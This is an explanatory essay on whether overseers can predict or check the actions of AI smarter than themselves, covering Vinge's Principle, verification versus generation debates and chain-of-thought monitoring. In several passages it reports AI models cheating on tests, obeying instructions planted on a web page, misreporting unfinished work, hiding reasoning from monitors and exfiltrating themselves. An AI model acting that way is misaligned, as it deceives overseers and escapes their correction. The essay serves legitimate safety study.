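# Can transparency make the actions of a smarter-than-human AI predictable?

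## Why a smarter agent's actions are thought to be unpredictable

Vingean unpredictability, named after the American science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is the inability to predict the exact actions of an agent smarter than oneself in some domain, even when one can predict the result the agent will bring about. The idea is now common in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from doing harm. It matters there because an overseer (the person, team or weaker AI that tries to judge a system's actions before or while they happen) would like to know what the system is about to do. If the system is better at the task than the overseer, there is a fairly convincing argument that the overseer cannot fully know this.

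### Vinge's unwritten story

Vinge ran into the problem while writing fiction. In 1962, in his last year of high school, he planned a story about the first man whose mind is linked directly to a computer. He recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that his younger sister found the plot dull, except for the chimpanzee on which the scientists first try the device. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story, "Bookworm, Run!", and sold it to *Analog*. The chimpanzee, who gained access to all the US government's files some weeks earlier, takes less than six hours to escape from the country's most secure base, elude a large armed force and work out that a spy ring exists. A general then opposes trying the device on a man, arguing that nobody can outthink something that is smarter by definition.

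The sequel with the human hero never appeared. When Vinge attempted something similar, Campbell's rejection letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge learned to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to show them only as children or in disguise. He also drew a broader lesson, that his usual method of extrapolating technology failed once the technology produced a mind greater than his own. In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, he described science-fiction writers hitting "an opaque wall across the future".

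Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, later stated the point about fiction as a rule in *Vinge's Law*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. The rule is that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. An author can cheat a little, for instance by spending months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, or by planting the materials for the solution a few chapters earlier. Such tricks mostly make the character seem faster, and speed is easier to fake than better thinking.

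### Vinge's Principle

The counterpart for real agents is Vinge's Principle, which is that if you could predict exactly what a smarter agent would do, you would be at least as smart as that agent in that domain. The usual illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 (*Chess and Informatics*).

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position could play at least as well as Deep Blue against Kasparov, by making the same moves. Deep Blue's programmers could not play nearly that well, so when they built a program that was better at chess than they were, they gave up the ability to know its exact moves.

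Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the argument into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition. The proof only rules out a person predicting every decision, unaided and in time to use the prediction. For example, a beginner can predict Deep Blue's move when it has only one legal way out of check, but this doesn't make the beginner any better at chess. Yampolskiy allows that people may still predict better than chance.

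One reader of the Arbital entry asked whether a person could work out Deep Blue's exact moves by going through its program with pencil and paper. This is possible in principle, and the entry allows for it with the proviso "without machine aid". But Deep Blue evaluated some 200 million possible moves per second, according to *The Chess Master and the Computer* in The New York Review of Books. A person checking one move a second without rest would need more than six years to retrace one second of that, which makes the method useless during a game. It is more useful to an overseer with computers, who can run a copy of a program, or read its plan before it acts, without being as good at the task as the program is.

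### Predictable results

Deep Blue's programmers knew a great deal about how it chose its moves because they had written the rule it used. *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human*, in Nautilus, describes the usual method as taking the possible moves one at a time, evaluating the resulting boards and ranking the moves accordingly. The programmers could therefore expect Deep Blue to steer towards winning positions, but they couldn't say which moves it would make to get there.

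*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives an everyday example in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but confidently expects to arrive. They would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town. They only need to believe that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the streets.

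Some readers thought this point was overstated. One of them compared it to a thermostat: if you set it to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature for months ahead, although nobody can tell when the heating will switch on. The comparison is fair, but the observer of the thermostat can't predict the heating because they don't know what the weather will be. Given the room's current temperature, they can say at once whether the heating should be on. In chess, the weaker player can already see everything that determines the best move and still cannot work it out.

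### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the asymmetry precise with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose an observer plays against Deep Blue and, at every turn, writes down the odds of each move it might make. In one position Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and the observer, who has no idea which is best, gives each of them 5%. These odds are well calibrated, since things the observer gives 5% do happen 5% of the time, but they are nearly useless as a guide to chess. RandomBlue, given the same position, picks its move at random according to the observer's odds.

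The observer assigns a 5% probability to each of 20 possible next moves, whether the opponent is Deep Blue or a player that moves at random. Yet the observer expects to lose the game against Deep Blue and, even if they play poorly, to win against the random player.

This would be a contradiction for an observer with unlimited computing power, who could run through Deep Blue's whole calculation and put 100% on its actual move every time. RandomBlue, drawing from those odds, would then play exactly like Deep Blue. A real observer can't do this. They believe Deep Blue will win because they know how it chooses its moves, and the list of odds for each move doesn't contain that belief.

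If the observer knows some chess, the difference is smaller but doesn't disappear. Suppose the observer assigns a total probability of 3% at each turn to moves that look like blunders, in case one of them is brilliant. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue will play at least one such move with a probability of 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or about 70%, and it will usually be a real blunder. Deep Blue will play such a move only when its search has found something the observer missed.

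Yudkowsky had tried out the idea earlier, in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), with a machine that picks chess moves at random according to his own guesses about what Kasparov would play. A reader proposed a machine that uses Kasparov's own probabilities for his moves instead, and expected it to easily beat both Yudkowsky and Yudkowsky's machine. The reader added that if Kasparov had been able to solve chess, the machine using his probabilities would play perfectly too. How much worse such a machine plays than Kasparov therefore depends on how well the forecaster understands chess.

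### What a surprising move tells the observer

Write EU[y] for Deep Blue's estimate of its chance of winning if it plays the move y. Leaving exact ties aside, Deep Blue plays x when

EU[x] > EU[y] for every other legal move y,

or, put more briefly, its choice is the move with the highest EU. The 5% or 40% that an observer assigns to a move is thus the observer's probability that this move will come out on top of a calculation they cannot do themselves.

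The observer's odds may also be uneven, with 40% on a bishop capture and 1% on a seemingly pointless pawn move at the edge of the board. If Deep Blue moves the pawn, the observer learns that EU[pawn move] is greater than EU[capture]. The capture may have been worse than it looked, but the pawn move also had to beat every other move on the board, most of which had looked better too. It is more plausible that the observer badly underrated the pawn move than that they overrated everything else. If so, Deep Blue's best option is probably better than any the observer thought it had, and the observer should expect to lose sooner or by more. If RandomBlue had made the same pawn move, the observer would conclude that it had randomly selected a bad move, and would expect to win sooner.

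A strange step by a capable agent may be what makes its plan work, so an overseer can't dismiss it as a mistake just because they don't understand it. This inference depends on the overseer being confident that the agent is much more capable than they are and searches reliably. If a system is brilliant at some tasks and erratic at others, a strange step could be either a mistake or an essential part of its plan.

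### Where the principle stops

Vinge's Principle fails in simple, closed domains such as tic-tac-toe, the standard example. People can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a perfect machine can do no better than draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, and its moves are unsurprising.

The unpredictability is also limited to a particular domain. A novice cannot predict a strong chess program's moves, but does know that it will not reach out and tip the board over. *Chess bots do not have goals* similarly observes that a chess bot does not bait weak opponents into mistakes or seek out more games to win, because its training rewarded only choosing well among legal moves.

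The principle still leaves the observer with some knowledge, and the Arbital contributors reject outright the conclusion that it leaves none. Someone who found a large alien machine might recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way to move electrical energy, and infer that a capable designer had built it, without knowing what the energy was for. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen making a similar point, that even in a world dominated by AI, the laws of physics would let people rule out some possibilities.

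A smarter agent can be expected to win only if it starts with enough resources, a limit that gets less attention than the unpredictability of its actions. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, an amateur rated about 1100, tested this against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. A player at that level would normally have perhaps one chance in a million of winning. titotal won about 2% of the games when Stockfish played without a rook, about 50% when it played without its two bishops, and about 90% when it played without its queen. To predict whether a smarter agent will get its way, an overseer needs to know what resources it has as well as how clever it is.

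### Options nobody thought of

Chess makes the problem look easier than it is, because an observer can at least list every legal move, and outside games there is no such list. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our own minds, and so cannot say precisely what it can and cannot do. Being smarter than us is the classic way for an agent to be uncontainable, but a program that is less competent than a person overall may also surprise people, simply because it may search among options they find hard to picture.

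He uses "strong" uncontainability only for an agent that knows facts we don't and can use them in strategies we wouldn't recognise as successful even if we saw them in advance. His example is an 11th-century household that wants to cool its rooms. Its members would understand a plan to run cold river water over the surfaces of the house, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because they lack the physics that explains why it works. This case is worse for an overseer than the Deep Blue case because even seeing the plan may not help.

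How likely this is depends on how "rich" the domain is. *Rich domain* defines a domain as rich, relative to our intelligence, to the extent that its search space is too large and irregular for us to find all the best strategies and its known rules don't let us easily prove that some event can't happen. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky distinguishes logical chess, in which the board is the entire universe and the rules are its laws of physics, from real-world chess. Only the real-world game is rich. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* notes that a player in a real game could, for example, annoy or drug the opponent, bribe the referee, or switch the pieces while nobody is looking.

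Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its exact moves even though it played something very close to logical chess, so a large search space is enough to make exact moves unpredictable. A rich domain also allows kinds of moves that the observer never considered. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* states that superhuman performance in a rich domain strongly implies uncontainability. This holds only if more thinking turns up better solutions. If one answer is good and all the others are equally bad, as with the combination to a safe, a smarter searcher may do no better than a person.

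Anyone who has to approve an AI before switching it on faces the same difficulty, because they must judge the design without knowing what the system will sense or do. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares study the case where the judge is an AI reasoning about its more intelligent successors.

### How a current AI agent works

Deep Blue searched using a procedure that its programmers had written. The AI agents of 2026 work differently, and the arguments for an exception depend on those differences.

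The core of such an agent is a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These numbers pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines information from different places in the text and transforms the numbers using weights, which are values set during training. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and they contain everything the model computes on the way to its output. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again for the next.

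Drawing tokens at random makes the exact wording of an answer unpredictable in the same trivial sense as a die roll. RandomBlue is unpredictable in this way too. An overseer can mostly ignore this kind of unpredictability, because they want to predict the AI's actions, and it makes no difference whether a program calls a variable "total" or "sum".

Most current models write at some length before they answer or act, and this text is called the chain of thought. A standard network has a fixed number of layers for each token, but the model can do more computation by writing down intermediate results and using them in later steps. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, note that large models often use the chain to check a solution and explore alternatives, although they catch only some of their errors. The chain may not include all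 of a model's reasoning, because networks can also reason within their layers. Chess networks, for example, can learn to look a few moves ahead this way.

A language model becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it act. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a file edit. The program runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, sometimes for hundreds of steps. This is very different from logical chess, because the agent can take any action its tools allow.

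Training has two main stages. In imitation training, developers show the model an enormous amount of mostly human-written text and adjust its weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. They then teach it to behave as an assistant, using examples of good answers that people have written or chosen. A model trained only this way would resemble RandomBlue in one respect. It would pick its next step at random, weighted by how likely a person would be to take it, and nothing would push it towards steps that work better than a person's.

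In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a problem many times, and an automatic check scores each attempt by its result, such as whether the tests pass or the final answer is correct. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable, including their chains of thought, whatever route they took. Nobody has to know the route in advance or understand it afterwards. In this respect the model becomes more like Deep Blue, which also chose moves only by their expected result. But a language model is harder to oversee in one way, because its developers have to infer what it is aiming for from its behaviour, whereas Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal down.

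Four features of these systems have nonetheless led people to think an overseer could foresee more of their actions than Vinge's Principle suggests. They reason in readable text, so an overseer may be able to follow the thinking behind an action before it happens. An overseer can also inspect every weight and activation inside them, which nobody could do with Kasparov's brain. They learned to behave by imitating people, so their actions may stay within the range that people would recognise. Finally, each generation is only somewhat more capable than the one before, so overseers, perhaps with the previous generation's help, may never have to judge a system far more capable than they are.

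## What an overseer could learn from reading a system

An overseer could read a system's reasoning or inspect its internals. Even if this gave them an honest record of its thinking before the system acted, it is not obvious how much they would learn.

Suppose an agent that looks after a company's servers writes that it will delete a folder of old logs, then issues the command. If the surrounding program holds each command until somebody approves it, the overseer knows the exact action before it happens. But they may not know its consequences, because a billing system might still read from that folder on the last day of every month. They also may not know whether the purpose is to free disk space or to remove the record of what the agent did last week.

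Knowing an agent's actions, their purpose or their consequences doesn't guarantee knowing the others. A passenger being driven to the airport knows where the drive will end and why, but not which turns the driver will take. A patient who reads their prescription knows the action and usually the purpose, but may not know how the drug will affect their liver. Knowing an action's purpose is useful to an overseer because nobody can be certain of every consequence. It also helps the overseer guess the agent's later actions.

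### Review in place of prediction

Vinge's Principle concerns someone who predicts an action from the situation alone. An overseer who reads the agent's decision before the agent carries it out has a much easier task. A beginner who saw Deep Blue's chosen move on a screen a minute before the operator played it would know the move almost for certain, and could win games by copying such moves onto another board without being any better at chess. Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction doesn't apply to this beginner, because it covers only people who predict unaided.

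Reviewing an agent's written decisions works only if there is a pause between the decision and the action, and the agent then does what it wrote. Review also covers only decisions the agent has already made. An agent that works for hundreds of steps can't write down at the start how it will respond to a web page it first opens at step 50, so the overseer has to keep reading while the agent works. Anyone deciding whether to switch the agent on still has to predict what it will do.

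Before a match, Deep Blue's programmers had its code, but the program had not yet computed its moves. During the game, a record of its search would have been more useful than the code for predicting those moves.

Imagine a chess engine that prints its whole search tree, meaning every line of play it looks at and the score it gives to the position at the end of each line. In a tiny example, the engine compares a capture with a quiet pawn move and looks one reply ahead. Positive scores are good for the engine. After the capture, the opponent's two possible replies lead to +3 and −9. After the pawn move, they lead to +0.3 and +0.5. The opponent will pick whichever reply is worse for the engine, so the two moves are worth

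capture: min(+3, −9) = −9

pawn move: min(+0.3, +0.5) = +0.3

and the engine moves the pawn. A reader who liked the capture now sees the reply they had overlooked. They know the move and the reason for it, and they could have found neither.

Real trees are far too big to read like this. With 20 legal moves at every turn and four moves by each side, a full tree ends in 20⁸ positions, or 25.6 billion, which would take a person more than 800 years to read at one a second. But to confirm that the pawn move secures at least the score the engine gives it, the reader only has to look at every reply the opponent could make and one move for the engine at each of its own turns. That leaves 20⁴ positions, or 160,000, the square root of the full number, which would take under two days without sleep. This is still too slow for a game, and the reader has to trust the scores at the ends of the branches.

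### The argument from reading thoughts

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have often heard people in the AI industry, including a handful of lab leaders, argue that an AI could not deceive its makers because they would be able to read its mind. They set the argument out in *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. With its unspoken steps filled in, it goes roughly like this:

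1. An AI that is going to deceive or harm its operators has to think, at least once, that doing so would be useful.
2. The operators have full access to the AI's "brain", so they can read that thought.
3. They will understand enough of it to recognise the threat.
4. They can then do something about it.

The argument requires only that operators catch one thought about the purpose of the AI's plan. It allows that the AI may know things they don't, and may make plans whose consequences they couldn't follow.

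An AI plausibly has to think about deception before it deceives anyone, at least when the deception takes planning, since anyone who keeps up a lie for months has to track who believes what. But many harmful actions don't require harmful thoughts. The server agent could break the billing system while thinking only about disk space, and even a perfect reading of its thoughts would reveal nothing to report. Outcome-based reinforcement learning could also make a habit of something that happened to score well, such as describing a half-finished job as finished, without the model ever considering whether to mislead anyone.

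Yudkowsky and Soares first reply that people are bad at reading an AI's thoughts. They grant that reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, produce text that looks readable, but they call this text misleading and see ample room for an AI to hide thoughts. They expect smarter systems' thoughts to be harder to follow, and they doubt that weaker AIs could read them for us. Experiments can settle how readable a given system is. But even if the experiments go well, a reader might not understand a plan they can see in full.

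### The air conditioner in the thirteenth century

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's. The list is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. In item 36 he returns to his air conditioner example, this time showing the design to people of the thirteenth century.

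These readers could follow every pipe in the air conditioner's blueprint. Roughly, a pump compresses a gas, which heats it. The hot gas loses some of its heat in a coil outside the house, then expands, which makes it cold, and a fan blows the room's air past it. Nothing in the drawing is secret, but these readers don't know how pressure and temperature are linked. The Arbital entry *strong uncontainability* adds that people without this knowledge would not expect the blueprint to work even if they had somehow come up with it themselves.

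This is a good argument against relying on finished designs, but a weaker one against reading thoughts, because the medieval readers get only the drawing. The engineer's notes would include a remark such as "compressing the gas heats it, so let it cool before it expands". The readers could test that with a cylinder and a tight piston, and once they believed it, the drawing would begin to make sense. The Arbital entry allows for this, since its observers need only the background facts. A patient reader could learn those facts from reasoning that spells out the ones it relies on, though this might take years, and an author who wanted to mislead could choose which facts to include.

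The entry leaves open whether a superintelligence might have abilities that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them in use, just as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee. It matters a great deal whether we would be more like the chimpanzee or like a thirteenth-century blacksmith, who could learn physics.

Yudkowsky applies the air conditioner example to human minds, which people understand poorly and which are subject to odd effects such as optical illusions and hypnosis. A plan that works by influencing people is especially hard to review, because a reader who tests it may be influenced by it.

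### Whether checking is easier than producing

In items 28 to 30 of MIRI's list, Yudkowsky argues more generally that people can't check a smarter system's plans. He says that we can't go through all the possibilities it examines, and that its outputs take effect through a huge and partly unknown world. He adds that if it makes a plan we couldn't have made, it must be using something we don't know. He concludes that people couldn't check beforehand what he calls a pivotal act, one big enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

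Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He calls Yudkowsky's claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident, citing practical experience in research and development, "where verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

Yudkowsky asks for more understanding than an overseer needs to check a plan. A person can confirm a chess move while skipping nearly all the lines the engine examined, and an overseer could likewise approve a plan without seeing the alternatives the system rejected. He also writes of understanding *all* the effects of a sequence of actions, a standard nobody applies when approving a bridge or a medicine.

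Factoring is about the clearest example supporting Christiano's view. John D. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) describes multiplying two 1000-digit primes and asking someone else to recover them. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second.

It is also a hand-picked case. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems have no quick method of solution. If they are right, checking is easier than solving for some problems, but only among those that are easy to check. For other problems, checking can be harder than solving. Anyone can write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can decide for every program whether it will ever stop.

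An overseer can avoid that difficulty by refusing any program that doesn't obviously stop. The same policy would work for an AI's plans, but the overseer would reject good plans that they couldn't understand, as a cautious medieval overseer would have rejected the air conditioner.

The comparison with ordinary research also understates the difficulty of overseeing an AI, because few engineers try to sneak a flaw past their colleagues. An AI that was trying to would need only one flaw, and could put it wherever the reviewer was least likely to look. But a flaw is usually far easier to confirm than to find, so the overseer only needs someone to point it out, perhaps another AI that developers have trained to raise objections.

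### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematics should be the best case for Christiano, and in autumn 2026 it provided an unusually large test. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the manuscripts, published on 6 October, covered 372 problems and were produced by an internal AI model. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, found that around 45% came with code in Lean. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Once it accepts a proof, nobody has to follow the argument to know that the conclusion holds.

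A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error in one of them had broken an argument, along with a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that the company revised 14 more and said an internal audit had found the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts found the error that led to the withdrawals.

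None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. This is weak evidence for machine checking, because about 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so three random withdrawals would all have come from that group about one time in six (0.55³ ≈ 0.17). The three also shared a single mistake, so they weren't independent cases. A better reason to trust the checked proofs is that Lean verifies each step. The episode is better evidence about the limits of reading a model's thoughts. A sign error can occur without any bad intention, so only checking the mathematics would have caught this one. Someone could have searched all of the model's reasoning for bad intentions without finding it.

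Even when Lean accepts a proof, a person still has to read the statement and check that it is the theorem they wanted. Xena gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A specialist would notice at once, but other statements are much longer. One version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of the standard library. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question open since 1960, came with a machine-checked proof of one of its corollaries.

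Peter Woit, who works on mathematical physics at Columbia University, makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he argues that the Lean code proves a weak kind of existence that the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes.

A machine-checked result can also come with an explanation that nobody has checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a deliberately faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. Their proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0, instead of the correct (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors and returned a valid proof.

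Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. For example, one estimate needs four extra derivatives in the written paper but five in the Lean version. The theorem holds, because Lean accepted a proof of it, but the written argument differs slightly from the one Lean checked. OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. An overseer in this position can be sure of the result and still be wrong to trust the explanation that came with it.

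People have to read the manuscripts without Lean code themselves, and that is a lot of reading. Buzzard looked at thirty in his own specialty, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal check. A colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, couldn't understand the paper on one of their favourite problems. Infobae also reports that the model used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro reasoning for the average result.

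Christiano may well be right that a mathematician can check a proof in much less time than they would need to find it. But the overseer has to compare the time they need to check a proof with the time the machine needs to produce it, and in October 2026 the machine was much faster.

### Plans that act on the world

Lean works because a mathematician can write down exactly what would count as success, which nobody can do for an instruction like "make our servers cheaper to run without causing trouble for anyone".

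Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they first tested whether frontier agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

This gap is in what AI can do, so it is only indirect evidence of how well people can check AI's work. It is still somewhat reassuring for an overseer, because the systems are weaker in areas where no automatic check exists, and the experts could recognise bad work. But rejecting a poor paper is easier than judging a brilliant or subtly dishonest one, and we can't infer from these tests how the same reviewers would do with an agent better at research than they are.

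Checking is also harder when the consequences come late. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* gives the example of structural calculations that seem fine for a building that will collapse in the first storm, and says that harder tasks are often harder to evaluate. Engineers avoid some of this problem by testing on a small scale. The server agent's overseer could run the deletion on a copy of the system and see what breaks, but would have to keep the copy running until the end of the month to notice the billing problem. Trials are much less useful when a plan can be carried out only once, or when its effects depend on how millions of people react.

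Christiano accepts that there are some plans no one could check. In a footnote he describes an AI that tampers with sensors by exploiting facts so unfamiliar that people couldn't recognise the tampering even after studying the proposed actions for a very long time. He also mentions bad actions that have no visible consequences for many years. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is largely about whether overseers will need to approve plans of this kind. Yudkowsky thinks any plan powerful enough to end the danger from other people's AIs must rely on facts that people don't know. Christiano expects AI to transform the world by being fast and cheap, and to speed up safety research, well before it needs a superhuman understanding of how the world works.

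Christiano expects most of what an overseer has to approve to resemble the server command, whose effects a competent person could trace with enough patience. Yudkowsky expects the plans that matter to resemble the air conditioner, leaving the overseer little to judge them by except their purpose. The evidence from 2026 doesn't fully fit either view, because AI produced mathematics that specialists struggled to read, but AI agents also wrote research papers that reviewers rejected.

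### What to do with a warning

If the overseer reads in the server agent's notes that it wants to delete the logs to hide last week's mistake, they can refuse the command without understanding how the network works, so the argument from reading thoughts holds for this one action.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if an alarm goes off whenever an AI notices that its preferences differ from its operators', the operators still won't know how to build an AI with better preferences. In their view, reading a mind falls far short of understanding it in detail or knowing how to change it. They compare the problem to hallucination, in which a model confidently makes up an answer. Users can see this happen, but according to Yudkowsky and Soares, no engineer is close to understanding exactly which mechanisms cause it, let alone removing them. Training the model until the alarm stops going off may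 only teach it to hide the thoughts that triggered it.

Item 26 of MIRI's list adds a competitive problem. Yudkowsky expects that if DeepMind discovered its system was planning to kill people and refused to run it, Facebook's AI laboratory would build a dangerous system two years later. Christiano agrees that the world might well respond unproductively even to a risk that everyone accepted. He is more hopeful about the science, because researchers can study deceptive behaviour in advance and learn a lot from failures that are not yet catastrophic. A warning sign found inside a system would then give them useful data, even before anyone knew how to fix the problem.

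A warning that a system is about to do something harmful is useful even if the overseer cannot fix the system, but how useful depends on how the overseer responds. Suppose the overseer catches 99% of harmful plans, with an independent chance of missing each one. If the overseer shuts the system down permanently at the first alarm, the chance that a harmful plan gets through is 1%. If the overseer only blocks the plans it catches and lets the system keep running, and the system forms 100 harmful plans in all, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

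## The case for relying on readable chains of thought

The argument from reading thoughts works only if operators can find the one thought that matters. This may be easier than it sounds with a language model, because the model does much of its hardest thinking in ordinary words.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) propose using an automated monitor to read a model's chain of thought and flag anything suspicious. The developer could then block the action, replace it with a safer one or look more closely. The authors expect the monitor to miss some misbehaviour, as every known way of overseeing AI does, and want developers to use it alongside other safeguards. The roughly forty authors include researchers from the competing companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and from the UK AI Security Institute. The deep learning pioneers Geoffrey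 Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the paper.

### Why hard tasks force reasoning into text

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, in which information moves up through a fixed stack of layers once for each token. A layer can use what the layers below it computed, for this token and for earlier ones, but nothing from its own level or above. A result that appears at the top can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token, which enters at the bottom on the next pass.

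Imagine a toy network with four layers, each of which can look up one number and add it to a total. The task is to start with 3, look up the current total in a table, add the number found there, and repeat until there have been eight additions. The table has a row for every total up to 100, and these are the rows that turn out to matter:

| Current total | 3 | 7 | 9 | 14 | 20 | 21 | 29 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
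| Number to add | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The four layers compute the running totals 7, 9, 14 and 20, and then the network has no layers left. A second pass doesn't help by itself, because none of its layers can use the 20 that the top layer produced. But if the network writes "20", the next pass can start from there and compute 21, 29, 32 and 37. Writing a row of dots instead would give the network more passes but wouldn't let it build a longer chain of sums, because the dots don't record the total.

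This works only if the steps depend on each other. Adding up 16 given numbers takes 15 additions, but a network can add eight pairs at once, then four, then two, then one, so four layers are enough. In the table task, the next row depends on the previous sum. Even there, a network might find a shortcut, such as working out for every row at once where two steps would lead, so it is hard to say exactly how much reasoning a given model can do without writing.

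In the example, the network also has to write only two of its eight totals, 20 and 37, so an overseer doesn't see the other six. Real models have dozens of layers, and each layer does far more than one addition, so they can do quite a lot of thinking between two tokens.

The design of the network also doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the text. A model could in principle write "teapot" whenever it meant 20. Korbak and colleagues think that current models don't do this because they learned from human text and tend strongly to use words as people do. Their "externalized reasoning property" combines the claim that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks with the claim that people can, by default, understand that chain of thought. The first claim follows from the architecture, but the second is an observation about models trained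 in a particular way, and different training could make it false.

### Reasoning that a model needs to write

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between necessity, where a model can't do the task without writing its reasoning down, and propensity, where it could do the task without writing but tends to write anyway.

A model's need to reason in text is a better basis for safety than its tendency to do so. The harms that worry these researchers most, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's computers, seem to need a lot of planning. If the model has to write out plans that long, it can't simply decide to keep them private.

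Much of the practical success of reading chains of thought so far may come from models' propensity to write out their reasoning, whether or not they need to. Models that cheat on a test have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and a model that fell for instructions planted on a web page wrote that it was transferring money because the website had told it to. Korbak and colleagues don't know how many of these models needed to write such things. A model might stop writing them if it learned that someone was reading its reasoning.

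Models are candid in their chains of thought because outcome-based reinforcement learning usually doesn't pressure them to make their reasoning look helpful and harmless. The chain of thought can then contain an intention that would get the model a bad score if it appeared in the answer. If a developer instead asks an ordinary chatbot to think step by step, the steps are part of the answer, and training has taught the chatbot to make its answers look helpful and harmless.

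Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning, especially as people trust AI systems with more important jobs. The server agent could delete a crucial folder with one short command and hardly any reasoning.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, point out a more serious gap, which is that a model may need its chain of thought for the task as a whole but not for the part the overseer cares about. In their example, a model has to convert a patient's laboratory results into familiar units, in written steps, before it can make a diagnosis. It can then take the patient's age into account within a single pass, so it doesn't have to mention age.

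They tested this on a difficult diagnosis task. They counted the chain of thought as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without one. They compared how often the model was right with and without a particular fact about the patient. For example, if it is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without, the fact must have influenced at least (50 − 40)/50, or 20%, of the correct answers. By this method, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed a chain of thought, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never mentioned either influence.

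Bürger and colleagues still expect chains of thought to become monitorable when the behavior an overseer is looking for itself requires many consecutive passes. A plan to deceive someone for months would plausibly require that many, but a slight bias in a diagnosis or a quick decision to cut a corner wouldn't.

### What could end the benefit

Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor chains of thought fragile. Much more outcome-based reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from readable English, because this training may no longer reward readability. Developers could also train the chain of thought directly, for instance to make it shorter or less offensive, and the model might then write whatever scores well instead of the reasoning it uses.

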